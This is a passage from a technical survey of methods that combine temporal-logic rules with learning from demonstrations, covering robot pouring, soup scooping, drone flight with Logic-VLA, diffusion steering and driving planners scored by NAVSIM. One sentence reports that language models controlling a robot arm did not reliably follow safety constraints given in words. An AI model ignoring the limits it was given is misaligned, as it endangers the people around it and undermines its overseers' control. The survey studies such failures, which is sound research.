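Innes and Ramamoorthy then used a PR-2, a two-armed research robot, which they steered with virtual-reality controllers. In the pouring task, the robot held a cup of rubber ducks in one hand and a container in the other. The demonstrators often tipped the cup too early because they could not see it well from a distance, so they added the rule "Don't tip the cup until you are close to the container".

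In the reaching task, the demonstration went from the edge of the table to a red cube. The researchers later added two requirements, to avoid a purple bowl and to visit a green cube. These requirements changed the task, whereas the pouring rule expressed what the demonstrators had been trying to do. The total loss handles both kinds of disagreement between rule and demonstration in the same way.

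| Task | Imitation loss, without → with the rule | Rule loss, without → with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pouring | 0.0033 → 0.0293 | 0.0833 → 0.0038 |
| Reaching | 0.0059 → 0.0710 | 0.1143 → 0.0104 |

The rule loss fell by more than 90% in both tasks, while the imitation loss rose about ninefold in one and twelvefold in the other. The rule loss measures closeness to the formula, and the paper does not report how many ducks were spilled.

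The robot satisfied the pouring rule by correcting an early wobble, delaying the full tip, and bringing the cup to the container sooner, rather than by holding the cup level throughout. The rule restricts tipping only while the cup is far from the container, so arriving early ends the restriction and lets the rest of the movement stay close to the demonstration. The faster approach is harmless when the cup holds rubber ducks, but if it held hot coffee, the rule's author might also have wanted to limit the cup's speed.

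The printed formula has a misplaced bracket and reads (G far) ⇒ level, "if the cup is always far away, it is level". Any path that comes close to the container satisfies this. The intended rule is G(far ⇒ level), "whenever the cup is far away, it is level". The program probably used the intended rule, because the path learned without the rule had a substantial rule loss even though it presumably reached the container and so would have satisfied the printed formula.

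### Recovering after a push

Innes and Ramamoorthy's network plans the entire movement from the initial scene. If someone knocks the arm and the cup empties, the plan has no step for going back to refill it. Wang, Figueroa and colleagues addressed this problem with a soup-scooping robot in *Temporal Logic Imitation* (2022). They also note that adding a formula as a loss term, as Innes and Ramamoorthy did, does not guarantee that the robot will satisfy the formula.

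The method divides the task into stages that sensors can distinguish: reaching for the soup, scooping it, carrying it and finishing. The robot learns a separate motion policy for each stage from at most three demonstrations. An automaton built from an LTL formula reads the sensors and selects the stage. The demonstrations show only the normal order, but the formula also lets the robot return to an earlier stage, so if it loses the soup while carrying it, it goes back to the pot.

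Replanning is not enough if the policy itself keeps tilting the spoon too far, because the robot could spill, return and spill again forever. Two properties prevent such a loop:

- Reachability: from any position, the policy for a stage leads to the next stage. Wang and colleagues use a type of motion policy that provably converges to its goal.
- Invariance: the policy does not leave its stage prematurely. The robot does not know the boundary in advance, so whenever it crosses one unexpectedly, the program places a flat barrier at the last good position. Near a barrier, the program reduces the part of the velocity that points into it and keeps the part that runs alongside.

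In simulations of a single stage, the researchers randomly shifted the starting positions, with a standard deviation of 30% of the workspace. An ordinary neural network trained by behavioural cloning succeeded in 58.6% of attempts, and in 76.0% with barriers. The convergent policy succeeded in 86.9%, and in 100% with barriers. The ordinary network still failed in some attempts with barriers because its movements sometimes stopped in the wrong place. On a real arm, six people disturbed the robot in a total of 30 trials, and it eventually completed the task in all of them.

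The guarantee is that the robot will finish the task through a permitted sequence of stages, however hard people push it. It depends on several assumptions:

- The number of pushes is finite.
- A push never puts the robot in a stage that was absent from the demonstrations.
- The set of robot positions belonging to each stage is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays inside the set.
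- The sensors detect every change of stage perfectly, and the expert's formula is right.

Even then, the robot may spill soup along the way, because it finds a boundary by crossing it. This is acceptable when the robot can easily try again, but not when the first violation breaks something. The method also assumes that the demonstrations succeed and already satisfy the formula, so its perfect score does not show what would happen if a demonstration conflicted with the formula.

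*Learning from Demonstrations Meets Symbolic Control* (Kumar, Anand and colleagues, 2026) uses a supervisor outside the learned policy to guarantee that the robot avoids obstacles and reaches its goal. The supervisor calculates a backup plan from the robot's dynamics and overrides the learned motion when that motion risks violating either requirement. The guarantee holds only if disturbances and measurement errors stay within assumed bounds. In *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026), the robot receives the temporal logic formula only at deployment.

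### When nobody has written the rule

All these methods need someone to write the formula. Cho, Jang and Park (2025), in *ILCL*, infer it from demonstrations, given a reward for the task and an environment in which the robot can practise. The method alternates between two steps:

1. A genetic algorithm combines and mutates formulas. It looks for one that all the demonstrations satisfy and that the behaviour of earlier learned policies violates as often as possible.
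2. Reinforcement learning trains a new policy to earn as much reward as it can while obeying that formula.

If the new policy gets its reward through a shortcut that the demonstrators avoided, the next search is for a formula that forbids it.

One task was to reach a goal while always avoiding red regions and avoiding blue regions until reaching green. The learned formula that Cho and colleagues print for this task had almost the right structure, with distance limits of 0.205, 0.267 and 0.081 instead of 0.2, 0.25 and 0.08. Paths that obeyed it broke the true rule 1.3% of the time. For another task, visiting red, green and blue in order, paths that obeyed the learned formula broke the true rule 18.5% of the time.

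The policies had more difficulty obeying the learned formula in new surroundings. In another task, a simulated gripper had to insert a peg while keeping it in contact with the hole. Training used holes tilted by up to 10 degrees, and the tests used tilts of 45 and 90 degrees in either direction. The policies violated the true rule in 63.3% of test attempts, though mostly by small amounts. Cho and colleagues partly blame the training method, which turns the formula into a weighted penalty, so it can favour reward over strict compliance. The method adjusts the weight during training, but a compromise of the kind η produces is still possible. A real arm did insert pegs into holes at three new angles, after four hours of further training for each angle.

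This method gives the demonstrations precedence over the rule, because a candidate formula scores zero if even one demonstration violates it. Shaky pouring demonstrations like those of Innes and Ramamoorthy would therefore eliminate "don't tip the cup early", even though their demonstrators had that rule in mind.

Good demonstrations can also yield rules that are too weak. Luo and colleagues extracted rules from 30 demonstrations of an arm moving an object past three boxes. Their program listed possible relations, such as "always right of the box" and "eventually above the box", discarded any that a demonstration violated, and kept those with the highest robustness. Eleven of the 12 rules it selected begin with "eventually". Such rules are weak because a robot could satisfy "eventually above the box" and still hit the box on the way. Selecting for robustness favours them because an "eventually"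 rule never has lower robustness than the matching "always" rule.

Faulty recordings cause further errors. In *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) altered a few values in recordings and tried to recover the original formulas. Their method accepts a formula if it fits a slightly corrected version of each recording. Its formulas were closer overall to the originals than those from earlier methods, but none of the ten was equivalent to its original.

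One of the original rules was "whenever the room is hot and occupied, the air conditioner is on at the next step". In three of four tests, the method returned "whenever the air conditioner is on, the room is occupied", which reverses the implication and omits the temperature. An air conditioner that never turns on satisfies the returned rule, so a person would need to check such a formula before using it to correct demonstrations.

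## Pretrained robot policies given a rule at run time

In most of the experiments so far, researchers already had the rule when they trained the robot. A robot's owner may want to add a rule later, such as "keep the can upright" or "stay below two metres", without retraining the robot each time. Two methods from 2026 allow this. Logic-VLA trains a policy once to accept STL formulas as input, so each task can come with a new formula. Temporal logic guidance leaves the trained policy unchanged and corrects each movement as the policy generates it.

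### A formula as an extra input

In *Logic-VLA*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a simulated quadcopter that flies through warehouses. The drone is controlled by π0.5, a vision-language-action model that they first trained on six tasks, each of which requires reaching certain regions in order. A formula given at run time adds a requirement on the drone's position, such as a maximum height or a line it must cross within ten seconds.

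A small neural network converts the formula into a form the policy can use. It treats the formula as a graph, so "always, from step 0 to step 50, height ≤ 2" becomes a node for "always" with its time limits, connected to a node for the comparison with its threshold. The network passes information up the graph, averages it and turns the result into a few tokens, which π0.5 receives along with the camera images and the instruction. Wang and colleagues first trained this network to predict the robustness of recorded flights, which is the margin by which each flight satisfies or violates a given formula.

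They did not need to record special flights for each rule. A program checked 3,000 existing flights against a large set of formulas, and a flight that happened to stay low could serve as a demonstration of "stay low". This produced 8,886 examples of a flight that satisfied a formula. It also produced 13,494 pairs in which one flight clearly satisfied the formula and another, on the same task and from a similar start, clearly violated it. Training then had two stages:

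1. The policy imitates the satisfying flights, with the matching formula as an input.
2. The policy learns from the pairs. A frozen copy from the end of stage 1 serves as a reference, and training aims for a fixed gap between the policy's improvement on the satisfying flight and its improvement on the violating one.

Suppose the frozen copy has an imitation loss of 0.50 on both flights in a pair. If training lowers the policy's loss to 0.45 on the satisfying flight and raises it to 0.60 on the violating flight, the gap is 0.15. Losses of 0.60 and 0.75 would give the same gap, but the policy would have become worse at imitating the satisfying flight. To discourage this, an extra penalty applies whenever the policy's loss on the satisfying flight rises above the frozen copy's.

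### Results on formulas absent from training

Wang and colleagues tested the policy on formulas from training, on formulas with the same structures but new thresholds and time limits, and on formulas with three structures held out of training. Each cell below gives the percentage of flights that satisfied the formula, then the percentage that completed the task.

| | Formulas from training | New thresholds and times | New structures |
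|---|---|---|---|
| No formula given | 41.3 / 90.5 | 50.0 / 93.9 | 56.8 / 89.3 |
| Stage 1 only | 61.7 / 87.2 | 59.5 / 91.2 | 64.5 / 85.2 |
| Imitation plus a reward for robustness | 76.2 / 68.5 | 71.1 / 75.9 | 77.5 / 68.6 |
| The same with the reward doubled | 78.8 / 45.0 | 72.1 / 47.4 | 81.8 / 42.0 |
| Logic-VLA (both stages) | 82.0 / 89.0 | 74.8 / 92.2 | 82.0 / 87.5 |

Logic-VLA raised satisfaction of the formula by 24.8 to 40.7 percentage points compared with the policy that received no formula, and lowered task success by at most 1.8 points. This is good evidence that Logic-VLA uses the formula and has not just memorised the ones from training.

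Logic-VLA obeyed the formula in 82% of flights for both familiar formulas and new structures, but the new structures were easier to satisfy by accident. It removed about 69% of the violations for familiar formulas, 58% for new structures and 50% for new thresholds and times, where it still broke the rule in a quarter of its flights. The two percentages in each cell measure obeying the formula and completing the task separately, so for new thresholds and times, the share of flights that did both could be anywhere from 67% to 75%.

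Rewarding robustness directly harmed task performance much more. The reward keeps growing after the drone has satisfied the formula, so a drone told to stay below 2 m earns more by flying at 0.5 m, even if its target is higher up. Innes and Ramamoorthy avoided this problem by setting their rule loss to zero once a path satisfied the rule. The fixed gap in stage 2 of Logic-VLA also limits how far training pushes the policy.

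### Does the formula have to be a graph?

Wang and colleagues also trained a version with the same two stages that received the formula as text at the end of the instruction. It satisfied 66.5% of familiar formulas, compared with 82.0% for the graph version. The difference was much smaller for new thresholds and times, at 70.1% compared with 74.8%. In that test, the text version achieved about 20 points of the graph version's 24.8-point gain, which suggests that most of the gain came from the matched training data.

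A written rule is less dependable if the system has not been trained to follow it. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) describes language models that controlled a robot arm and received a safety constraint only in words. The models did not reliably follow constraints even when they understood them. Ready-made skills raised task success but did not make the models safer, and GPT-6 Astra with these skills was the least safe combination tested.

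In *Beyond Natural-Language Instructions*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the policy's ordinary instruction with a temporal logic graph. They tested this on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark of drawers, switches and blocks. With a standard vision-language model, the policy completed five tasks in a row in only 30.8% of attempts, compared with 48.6% when given ordinary language. Extra training on robot data paired with graphs raised the figure to 62.3%. A version of Logic-VLA adapted to the benchmark reached 54.2%.

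CALVIN gives the robot one task at a time, so it is a weak test of complex formulas. Liu and colleagues tested those on a simulated arm, using 128 formulas held out from training. The graph policy's first proposed movement satisfied the formula 18.8% of the time. When a checker could search 256 proposals for one that worked, success rose to 59.6%, compared with 37.0% for a policy given ordinary language. All the policies solved every formula with a single goal, but the graph policy solved only 38.6% of those that combined several goals.

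### Steering a movement while it takes shape

A diffusion policy generates a short sequence of actions by starting with random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. During training, a program adds noise to demonstrated actions and a neural network learns to remove it. Different starting noise can lead to different movements in the same situation, so one policy can reproduce several ways of doing a task.

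*Temporal Logic Guidance for Action-Only Diffusion Policies with World Models* (Zoellner, Manganaris and Paleja, 2026) used such a policy to control a simulated arm that picks up a can and drops it into a box. The policy had learned from a mixture of human demonstrations and usually tilted the can on the way. The new rule was "always keep the can within 5° of upright".

The policy outputs only actions, while the rule concerns the can. The researchers therefore trained a world model, a second network that predicts the next state from the current state and action, on the same data as the policy. Each cleaning step then works as follows:

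1. The world model predicts where the current, partly cleaned actions would lead.
2. A program computes the robustness of the predicted states.
3. The gradient of that number shows how to change each action to raise it.
4. The policy takes its usual cleaning step, with an added shift in that direction.

As a formula,

next actions = cleaned actions + λ × gradient of robustness + fresh noise,

where λ sets the strength of the correction. If the predicted tilts are 2°, 4°, 9° and 6°, the worst moment is the third, and the gradient mainly changes the actions that lead up to it. The researchers also make a few further adjustments after the last cleaning step.

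| 50 attempts each | Average tilt | Broke the rule | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 8.51° | 84% | 100% |
| Best of several proposals | 8.42° | 82% | 98% |
| Steered policy | 1.93° | 4% | 100% |

Generating several movements and choosing the one with the highest robustness barely helped, because this can only select from what the policy already proposes, while steering can change the movement itself. The 4% is two attempts out of 50, so the true rate could be as high as about 14%, but the drop from 84% is far too large to be chance. The experiment covered only one rule and one task.

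The rule conflicted with the demonstrations here, since the policy had learned to tilt the can. The policy followed the rule because λ was large enough, and this didn't interfere with the task because an upright can fits into the box just as well.

### Goals that give no direction

Steering needs a robustness value that changes gradually. A rule such as "eventually the light is on" may take only two robustness values, −1 while the light is off and 1 once it is on. An arm that narrowly misses the switch then scores the same as one that moves away from it, and the gradient is zero.

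*Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime*, by the same group, addresses this. A network learns from demonstrations which event usually follows a movement, such as the light turning on or the drawer closing. At run time, the policy proposes several movements, and an automaton built from the formula selects the one most likely to lead to a useful event. The method uses the gradient only for rules whose satisfaction can be measured by degree, such as avoiding a region.

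On CALVIN, this controller satisfied six kinds of composite instruction 94.3% of the time on average, although its training data was unstructured human play. With three safety rules added at run time, gradient steering raised the share of attempts that both completed the task and followed the rule from 14% to 92.7%. A real arm learned to pour crackers from a box into a left and a right bowl, then alternated between the bowls for three full cycles in all five trials. The controller looks only one event ahead, so it cannot guarantee that it will satisfy every formula.

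The tests also exposed a weakness in two earlier methods, which generate future states directly from a formula. In their plans, the light went off or the drawer closed every time. But the robot's success rate was low when it carried out the planned actions, because they often did not cause the planned result.

### Corrections that go too far

A correction can satisfy the rule and still produce a movement unlike anything in the demonstrations, after which the policy may be unable to continue. *CS-Pi* (2026) therefore requires a corrected action to be both safe and likely under the original policy. Sampling complete actions from that policy until one obeys the rule would meet both requirements, but if only one in a thousand is safe, the robot needs a thousand samples on average for each decision.

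*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) describes a method that spreads small corrections over a robot's whole approach to an obstacle. When an arm had to put two groceries into a basket at the second safety level, the method succeeded in 90% of attempts, compared with 48% for a competing method called AEGIS. But when an obstacle forced the arm to bend its joints far beyond their usual positions, its success rate was 70%, lower than that of AEGIS.

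Eappen, Xiong and colleagues (2026) steer the plans of many mobile robots at once in *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion*. They note that related methods report success rates of only 50–80%, so their program checks each finished plan against the robot's signal temporal logic formula and generates a new one if it fails, up to 40 times. With 32 simulated robots, at least 84% of runs satisfied every robot's formula without a collision. The check applies only to the plan, and most of the remaining failures were collisions as the robots moved.

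### New formulas, new scenes and new dynamics

These experiments mostly test new formulas. Logic-VLA was tested on new thresholds and structures, but in the same ten warehouses and on the same six tasks. Its formulas only compared the drone's coordinates with fixed numbers. A rule such as "keep one metre away from any person" would also require the policy to recognise people in its camera images, which the tests did not cover. Zoellner and colleagues added one new rule to a familiar task. Eappen and colleagues could place the regions in a formula anywhere inside the area covered by training, but a larger map needed further work.

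*STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about new scenes, but its movements do not come from a pretrained policy. A vision-language model translates the instruction into STL, and a conventional planner computes a path that satisfies it. When objects were moved in three groups of simulated tasks, the system succeeded in 54–85% of attempts. Published success rates for π0.5 on the same altered tasks were 17–38%, although π0.5 did better on the original tasks, at 97% against 82%. STeP had an advantage in this comparison because its planner read the exact object positions from the simulator.

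A second test used 49 tasks that included deadlines, forbidden regions or a required order. The system completed the task and met every requirement in 80% of cases, compared with 20% for a version in which the language model wrote a cost function instead of an STL formula.

None of these experiments changed the dynamics after training, such as by making the can heavier or weakening a motor. The simulator moved Logic-VLA's drone directly to the positions the policy chose, so the drone did not have to fly there. New dynamics would be a particular problem for steering, because if the world model's predictions are wrong, the gradient can push the robot towards a violation while the predicted robustness improves.

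### If the instruction and the formula conflict

Wang and colleagues assume that the instruction and the formula never conflict. The drone could not obey both if, for example, the instruction sent it to a shelf 5 m away and the formula forbade it to go further than 3 m.

Logic-VLA's training doesn't cover what to do when a formula makes the task impossible. Its demonstrations came from flights recorded for the tasks, and no successful flight could have satisfied such a formula. The pairs compare two flights on the same task, but they don't teach the policy whether to prefer a flight that obeys the rule and gives up the task or one that completes the task and breaks the rule. The drone might fly to the shelf, stop at 3 m, or settle on 4 m, which would break the rule and still miss the shelf. The policy can't report the problem because it outputs only movements.

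Experiments with contradictory instructions suggest that a pretrained policy would often carry out a familiar task even when a rule conflicted with it. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eight vision-language-action models on instructions that contradicted themselves or the scene. When the instruction contradicted itself, π0.5 still completed the original task in 93.8% of attempts, compared with 95.0% for the valid instruction. Models that failed to complete the task often still moved towards the original object, so a failure was not necessarily a refusal. Asking the models to check the instruction first did not reliably help. For one model, it reduced completion by 20.8 percentage points with contradictory instructions but by 38.8 points with valid ones.

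This evidence is indirect because those models had no separate input for rules and were not trained to obey them. Stage 2 of Logic-VLA might shift the balance towards the formula, but it is hard to predict how far, because doubling the weight on robustness in the rival method cut task success by more than 20 points even with compatible formulas. The balance is also uncertain with steering, where it visibly depends on λ. If someone asked the robot to empty a can while the upright rule was active, a large λ would leave the can full, while a small one would let the robot pour.

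Yüksel and Aksaray (2026), in *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models*, decide in advance that the rule takes precedence over the policy's preferences. In their example, a robot is looking for a TV remote, and the rule requires it to reach a charger within 60 steps. Before each step, a program checks every possible move to see whether the robot could still reach the charger in time if it made that move and then went straight there. Moves that fail the check get a probability of zero, and the others keep their relative probabilities. If the policy gives 0.6 to going forward, 0.3 to left and 0.1 to right, and going forward would put the charger out of reach, the new probabilities are 0, 0.75 and 0.25.

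The policy therefore pursues its task only as far as the rule allows. The guarantee requires a known map, exact knowledge of how each action moves the robot, and a second policy that can satisfy the rule on its own. If the charger is already out of reach, every move fails the check and the calculation has no solution, so the designer must also decide what the robot should do in that case.

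## Human driving logs combined with traffic-rule scores

The robot experiments mostly tested one or two rules at a time, but a car has to satisfy many at once. Developers have large collections of human driving for it to imitate, though the drivers sometimes break the rules, occasionally for good reason. NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark for driving software, contains both recordings of human drivers and a program that scores any path against a set of driving rules.

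### How NAVSIM scores a path

In each test scene, the planner (the software that chooses the car's path) receives sensor data such as camera images, the car's recent motion and a command such as "left". It outputs a path for the next four seconds. A simulator moves the car along this path while, in version 1, the other road users repeat their recorded movements. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026), which used 12,146 test scenes, gives the formula:

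score = collision × road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

- Collision: 1 if the car causes no collision, otherwise 0, or ½ for some collisions. *MORE* (2026) explains that hitting a static object carries the softer penalty.
- Road: 1 if the whole outline of the car stays on the drivable area, otherwise 0.
- Progress: a number from 0 to 1 for how far the car gets, compared with an estimate of how far it could safely get.
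- Time to collision: 1 if the car keeps a sufficient safety margin in time, otherwise 0.
- Comfort: 1 if the car stays within limits on acceleration and jerk, otherwise 0.

The first two checks multiply the rest of the score, which is a simple way to rank them above the other rules. A fast, smooth path that leaves the road therefore scores 0. A path that fails only the time-to-collision check can still score 7/12, or about 0.58.

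### Two teachers for one planner

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hydra-MDP*, trained a planner on both the human recordings and the rule scores, and won that year's NAVSIM challenge. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hydra-MDP++*, simplified the design and added more rules. Both planners choose from a fixed menu of up to 8,192 paths, which the researchers made by grouping 700,000 recorded paths into clusters. For each training scene, the planner has two teachers:

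1. The human teacher gives every path on the menu a target probability proportional to exp(−d²), where d is its distance from the path the human drove. A path at distance 1 gets 37% of the weight of an exact match, and a path at distance 2 gets 2%. The planner learns to predict these probabilities from its sensors.
2. The rule teacher is a program that simulates every path on the menu and records its result on each check. It knows the true positions of the road edges and the other cars, which the planner has to work out from its sensors. The planner learns to predict each result with a separate output.

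A driving log shows one acceptable path through a scene, while the rule scores also cover thousands of paths that nobody drove there, including those that end in a crash.

The training loss adds the errors on the two kinds of prediction. If the human driver crossed the edge of the road, the planner can learn both that the path is humanlike and that it fails the road check. The conflict has to be settled only when the planner picks a path. It takes the one with the highest value of

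w₁ log(human-likeness) + w₂ log(collision) + w₃ log(road) + w₄ log(5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress).

Li and colleagues tried many combinations of weights in 2024. The best combinations typically had weights of 0.01–0.1 for human-likeness, 0.1–1 for collision and road, and 1–10 for the last term.

Suppose path A has a human-likeness of 0.5 and a predicted road score of 0.5, while path B has 0.05 and 0.99, and they are equal on everything else. If all the weights are 1, the planner picks A, because its tenfold advantage in human-likeness outweighs B's twofold advantage on the road check. With weights of 0.05 for human-likeness and 0.5 for the road, A's advantage in weighted log score is 0.12 and B's is 0.34, so the planner picks B. The rules therefore usually outweigh the recordings, which is unsurprising because the researchers wanted to do well on a benchmark made up of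 rule scores.

### What the rule teacher added

The 2024 experiments separate the contributions most clearly. All figures are percentages:

| Version | Collision | Road | Progress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human teacher only | 97.2 | 89.1 | 76.0 | 80.9 |
| One overall rule score as the target | 97.5 | 88.9 | 74.8 | 80.2 |
| Human teacher and separate rule scores | 97.9 | 91.7 | 77.6 | 83.0 |
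| The same with tuned weights | 98.1 | 96.1 | 77.8 | 85.7 |
| The same with progress as a further target | 98.3 | 96.0 | 78.7 | 86.5 |

The separate rule scores added 2.1 points, and tuning the weights added another 2.7. Most of the improvement came from staying on the road, as the share of scenes in which the car left the road fell from 10.9% to 3.9%. Using the overall score as the target did slightly worse than imitation alone, which Li and colleagues attribute to the score's irregular distribution. An overall score of 0 also doesn't show whether a path hit a car or left the road.

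Neither set of experiments includes a planner trained only on the separate rule scores, so they cannot show how much the human recordings add once the rules are there. The nearest comparison is PDM-Closed, a hand-written planner that follows rules and is given the true positions of everything around it. It scored 89.1, although a problem with how the benchmark implements the planner's braking may have lowered the result. Hydra-MDP++ with a larger image network scored 91.0 using only cameras and the car's own status.

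In their 2025 results, Li and colleagues list an imitation-only baseline at 83.0, but every figure in that row matches those for the 2024 planner with two teachers, so the row may be a copying error. The other imitation planners in the same table scored 83.4–84.0. Hydra-MDP++ with a small image network scored 86.6, which is 2.6 points above the best of these, although the planners also differ in design and sensors.

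Additional rules brought smaller gains and lowered some other scores. With the small network, teaching the planner about driving direction, lane keeping and traffic lights raised compliance with driving direction from 97.5% to 98.9% and with lane keeping from 65.5% to 67.2%, but progress fell from 80.4 to 79.2. With the larger network, the road score also dropped, from 98.6 to 97.8. The traffic-light rule could make almost no difference because the planner already passed that check in 99.9% of scenes.

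### When the human driver failed the same check

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) introduced version 2 of NAVSIM. The score is now a weighted average multiplied by the results of four checks, which cover collisions, staying on the road, driving direction and traffic lights. In the average, progress and time to collision each have a weight of 5, while lane keeping and two measures of comfort each have a weight of 2.

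Version 2 also compares the planner with the human who drove the same scene. *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) states the human-reference filter as a formula, which applies to each check separately:

- If the human scored 0 on the check, the planner gets 1.
- Otherwise, the planner gets its own score.

Suppose a car leaves the marked road to pass a parked truck, with a progress score of 0.8 and perfect results on everything else. Its weighted average is

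(5 × 0.8 + 5 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 1) / 16 = 15/16 = 0.9375.

Without the filter, the road check multiplies the path's 0.9375 by 0, so the path scores 0. If the human driver also left the road, the filter changes the road check's result to 1, and the path scores 0.9375.

Cao and colleagues give two reasons for the filter. First, the labels can be wrong. If the map misplaces the road edge, for example, a careful driver would seem to have left the road. Second, some breaches are sensible, such as briefly entering the opposite lane to get round an obstacle. In both cases, an unfiltered score would penalise a planner for matching the human's good driving.

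However, the filter removes the penalty for much more than the human's manoeuvre, because the formula uses only the human's score of 0, not where, when or by how much the human broke the rule. If the human put two wheels over the left edge of the road to pass the truck, a planner could drive the whole car onto the pavement on the right two seconds later and still get 1 on the road check. If its other results were the same as before, it would score 0.9375. The collision check would still apply if someone were standing on the pavement, unless the human had failed that check too.

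The filter is too narrow in one respect, because it does not activate when the human scores ½, which the collision and direction checks can return. If the human scored ½ for briefly entering the opposite lane, a planner that copied the human's driving exactly would also score ½, and its total would be halved.

A better filter would measure the size of the breach, as STL robustness does. If the human went 0.3 m over the edge, the benchmark could allow up to 0.3 m and still penalise a planner that went 2 m over. This would stop a small, justified breach from cancelling the rule, though it would not help with a misplaced road edge elsewhere in the scene.

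There is only indirect evidence of how often the filter changes a score. In a different simulator, Zhou and colleagues replayed 3,888 recorded human drives. The human's car collided in 0.1% of cases when the other vehicles also repeated their recorded movements, and in 17.6% when a simple rule-based model controlled them. NAVSIM version 2 can also use this kind of model to control traffic. If the human's reference score came from such a simulation, the filter could excuse planners because of collisions that never happened on the road.

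The first version of the code also applied the filter incorrectly. It changed the results of individual checks but could calculate the total from the old ones. In the parked truck example, the output would have shown 1 for the road check but still a total of 0. The developers corrected this in September 2025. *WA-JEPA* (2026) explains that the new code recalculates both the multiplied checks and the weighted average after filtering.

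Scores from before and after the correction therefore cannot be compared with each other. Neither set can be compared with the extended score of 80.6 that Li and colleagues report for Hydra-MDP++ with its small network, because their formula has no filter and uses different weights, which add up to 22.

### Starting where the human never was

Version 1 always starts the planner where the human was, so it does not test whether a car can recover after drifting off course. Version 2 adds a second stage to test this. Cao and colleagues rendered new camera images from positions up to 2 m to either side of where the human ended up after four seconds, and from positions further ahead or behind. The planner must choose a path from each position, and its results count most for the positions closest to where its first path ended.

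The additional stage makes the benchmark better at predicting closed-loop driving, in which a simulator runs the planner repeatedly and each mistake affects what happens next. Across 83 planners, a reduced version of the two-stage score explained 80% of the variation in closed-loop results, compared with 70% for a single-stage score.

Two recent planners that learn from rule scores do very well on ordinary scenes but much less well on navhard, a difficult set that uses both stages:

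| Planner | Training | Version 2, ordinary scenes | Version 2, navhard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLOVER | Human recordings and rule scores | 90.4 | 48.3 |
| Code WAM | Human recordings and rule scores | 92.1 | 50.6 |
| DriveFuture | Human recordings | 89.9 | 55.5 |

*CLOVER* (Ang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the rules to create more demonstrations. A program proposed many paths for each scene, with different speeds and positions on the road, and kept a varied selection of those with high rule scores. The planner then learned to propose both these paths and the human's. *Code WAM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to predict rule scores and combined it with a program that calculates how the car will move under each plan.

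*DriveFuture* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains a planner to imitate human paths, predict how the scene will develop and map its surroundings, without using rule scores as a training target. The planner led the navhard leaderboard in April 2026, so a planner can evidently do well off course without training on rule scores. This does not show that rule scores are useless there, because the three designs differ in many other ways.

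The drop from about 90 to about 50 also exaggerates the difficulty, because the benchmark multiplies the scores from its two stages. A planner that scored 0.75 in each stage would score 0.56 overall.

### New destinations from the same starting point

Zhou and colleagues tested planners on destinations that the human driver had not chosen. They kept the first second of each recorded drive and generated plausible alternative routes, such as turning left where the human went straight. This produced about 9,100 test cases. A planner that merely extends the car's recent motion should do badly on many of them.

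The study compared a planner that imitates human drivers with one trained by reinforcement learning, through trial and error in a simulator. The reward included penalties for coming within a metre of another vehicle, leaving the road and changing speed or direction abruptly, and bonuses for making progress and reaching the destination. A third planner learned from the same reward but also received the imitation planner's internal features.

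| | Imitation only | Rule reward only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached a new destination | 30.8% | 4.1% | 49.6% |
| Collided on the way | 15.6% | 32.8% | 22.3% |
| Left the road | 8.9% | 56.3% | 26.8% |
| Got stuck | 44.7% | 6.8% | 1.3% |
| Reached the human's destination | 51.0% | 4.4% | 58.0% |

The combined planner added 19 percentage points on new destinations and 7 on the original ones. But it collided more often than the imitation planner and left the road three times as often. Its main benefit was that the car got stuck less often. Among attempts that did not get stuck, the imitation planner reached its destination 56% of the time and the combined planner 50%. This comparison may favor the imitation planner if it got stuck in the hardest cases, but it provides no evidence that the rules made the driving safer.

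The reward may explain why, since each step in contact with another vehicle subtracts 1 point and each step off the road subtracts at most 2, whereas reaching the destination adds 10. The best version also multiplied the reward for progress by ten. A large enough reward can outweigh a prohibition, as with the penalty for lava in the grid world. When the researchers instead multiplied the two safety penalties by five, the share of cars that left the road fell from 26.8% to 23.9%, but collisions rose from 23.0% to 27.3%.

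The poor result for rules alone is weak evidence of how well such a reward could work with more training. The rules-only planner learned from scratch in ten passes over the training scenes, while the combined planner started with features learned from a far larger set of recordings. With this amount of training, the human examples were necessary for good performance.

Zhou and colleagues credit an earlier paper, Waymo's *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2023), with the first use of a weighted combination of imitation and reinforcement learning on a large amount of real human driving data. The combination was meant to make planners more robust in difficult situations.

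### From four seconds to a whole route

A planner could earn high rule scores over four seconds and still drive badly over a whole route. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for eight planners tested on both NAVSIM version 1 and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes and simulated traffic that reacts to the car.

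The rankings agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means identical order). In a separate comparison of seven planners, the distance between the planned path and the human's path did not correlate significantly with closed-loop driving quality. Rule scores are therefore a much better guide to driving quality than closeness to the human's path.

Some individual checks predicted the closed-loop ranking better than others. The correlation was 0.83 for progress, 0.71 for staying on the road, 0.59 for time to collision and 0.45 for avoiding collisions. All eight planners passed the collision check at least 97.8% of the time, so their scores on it differed little. SafeDrive had the best results on all three safety checks but came fifth in closed-loop driving.

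Wang and colleagues blame SafeDrive's caution, which they say led to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation fits their data poorly, because by their account the version of Bench2Drive they used reports slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit. SafeDrive may still have got stuck by refusing to enter gaps in traffic, but they did not test this.

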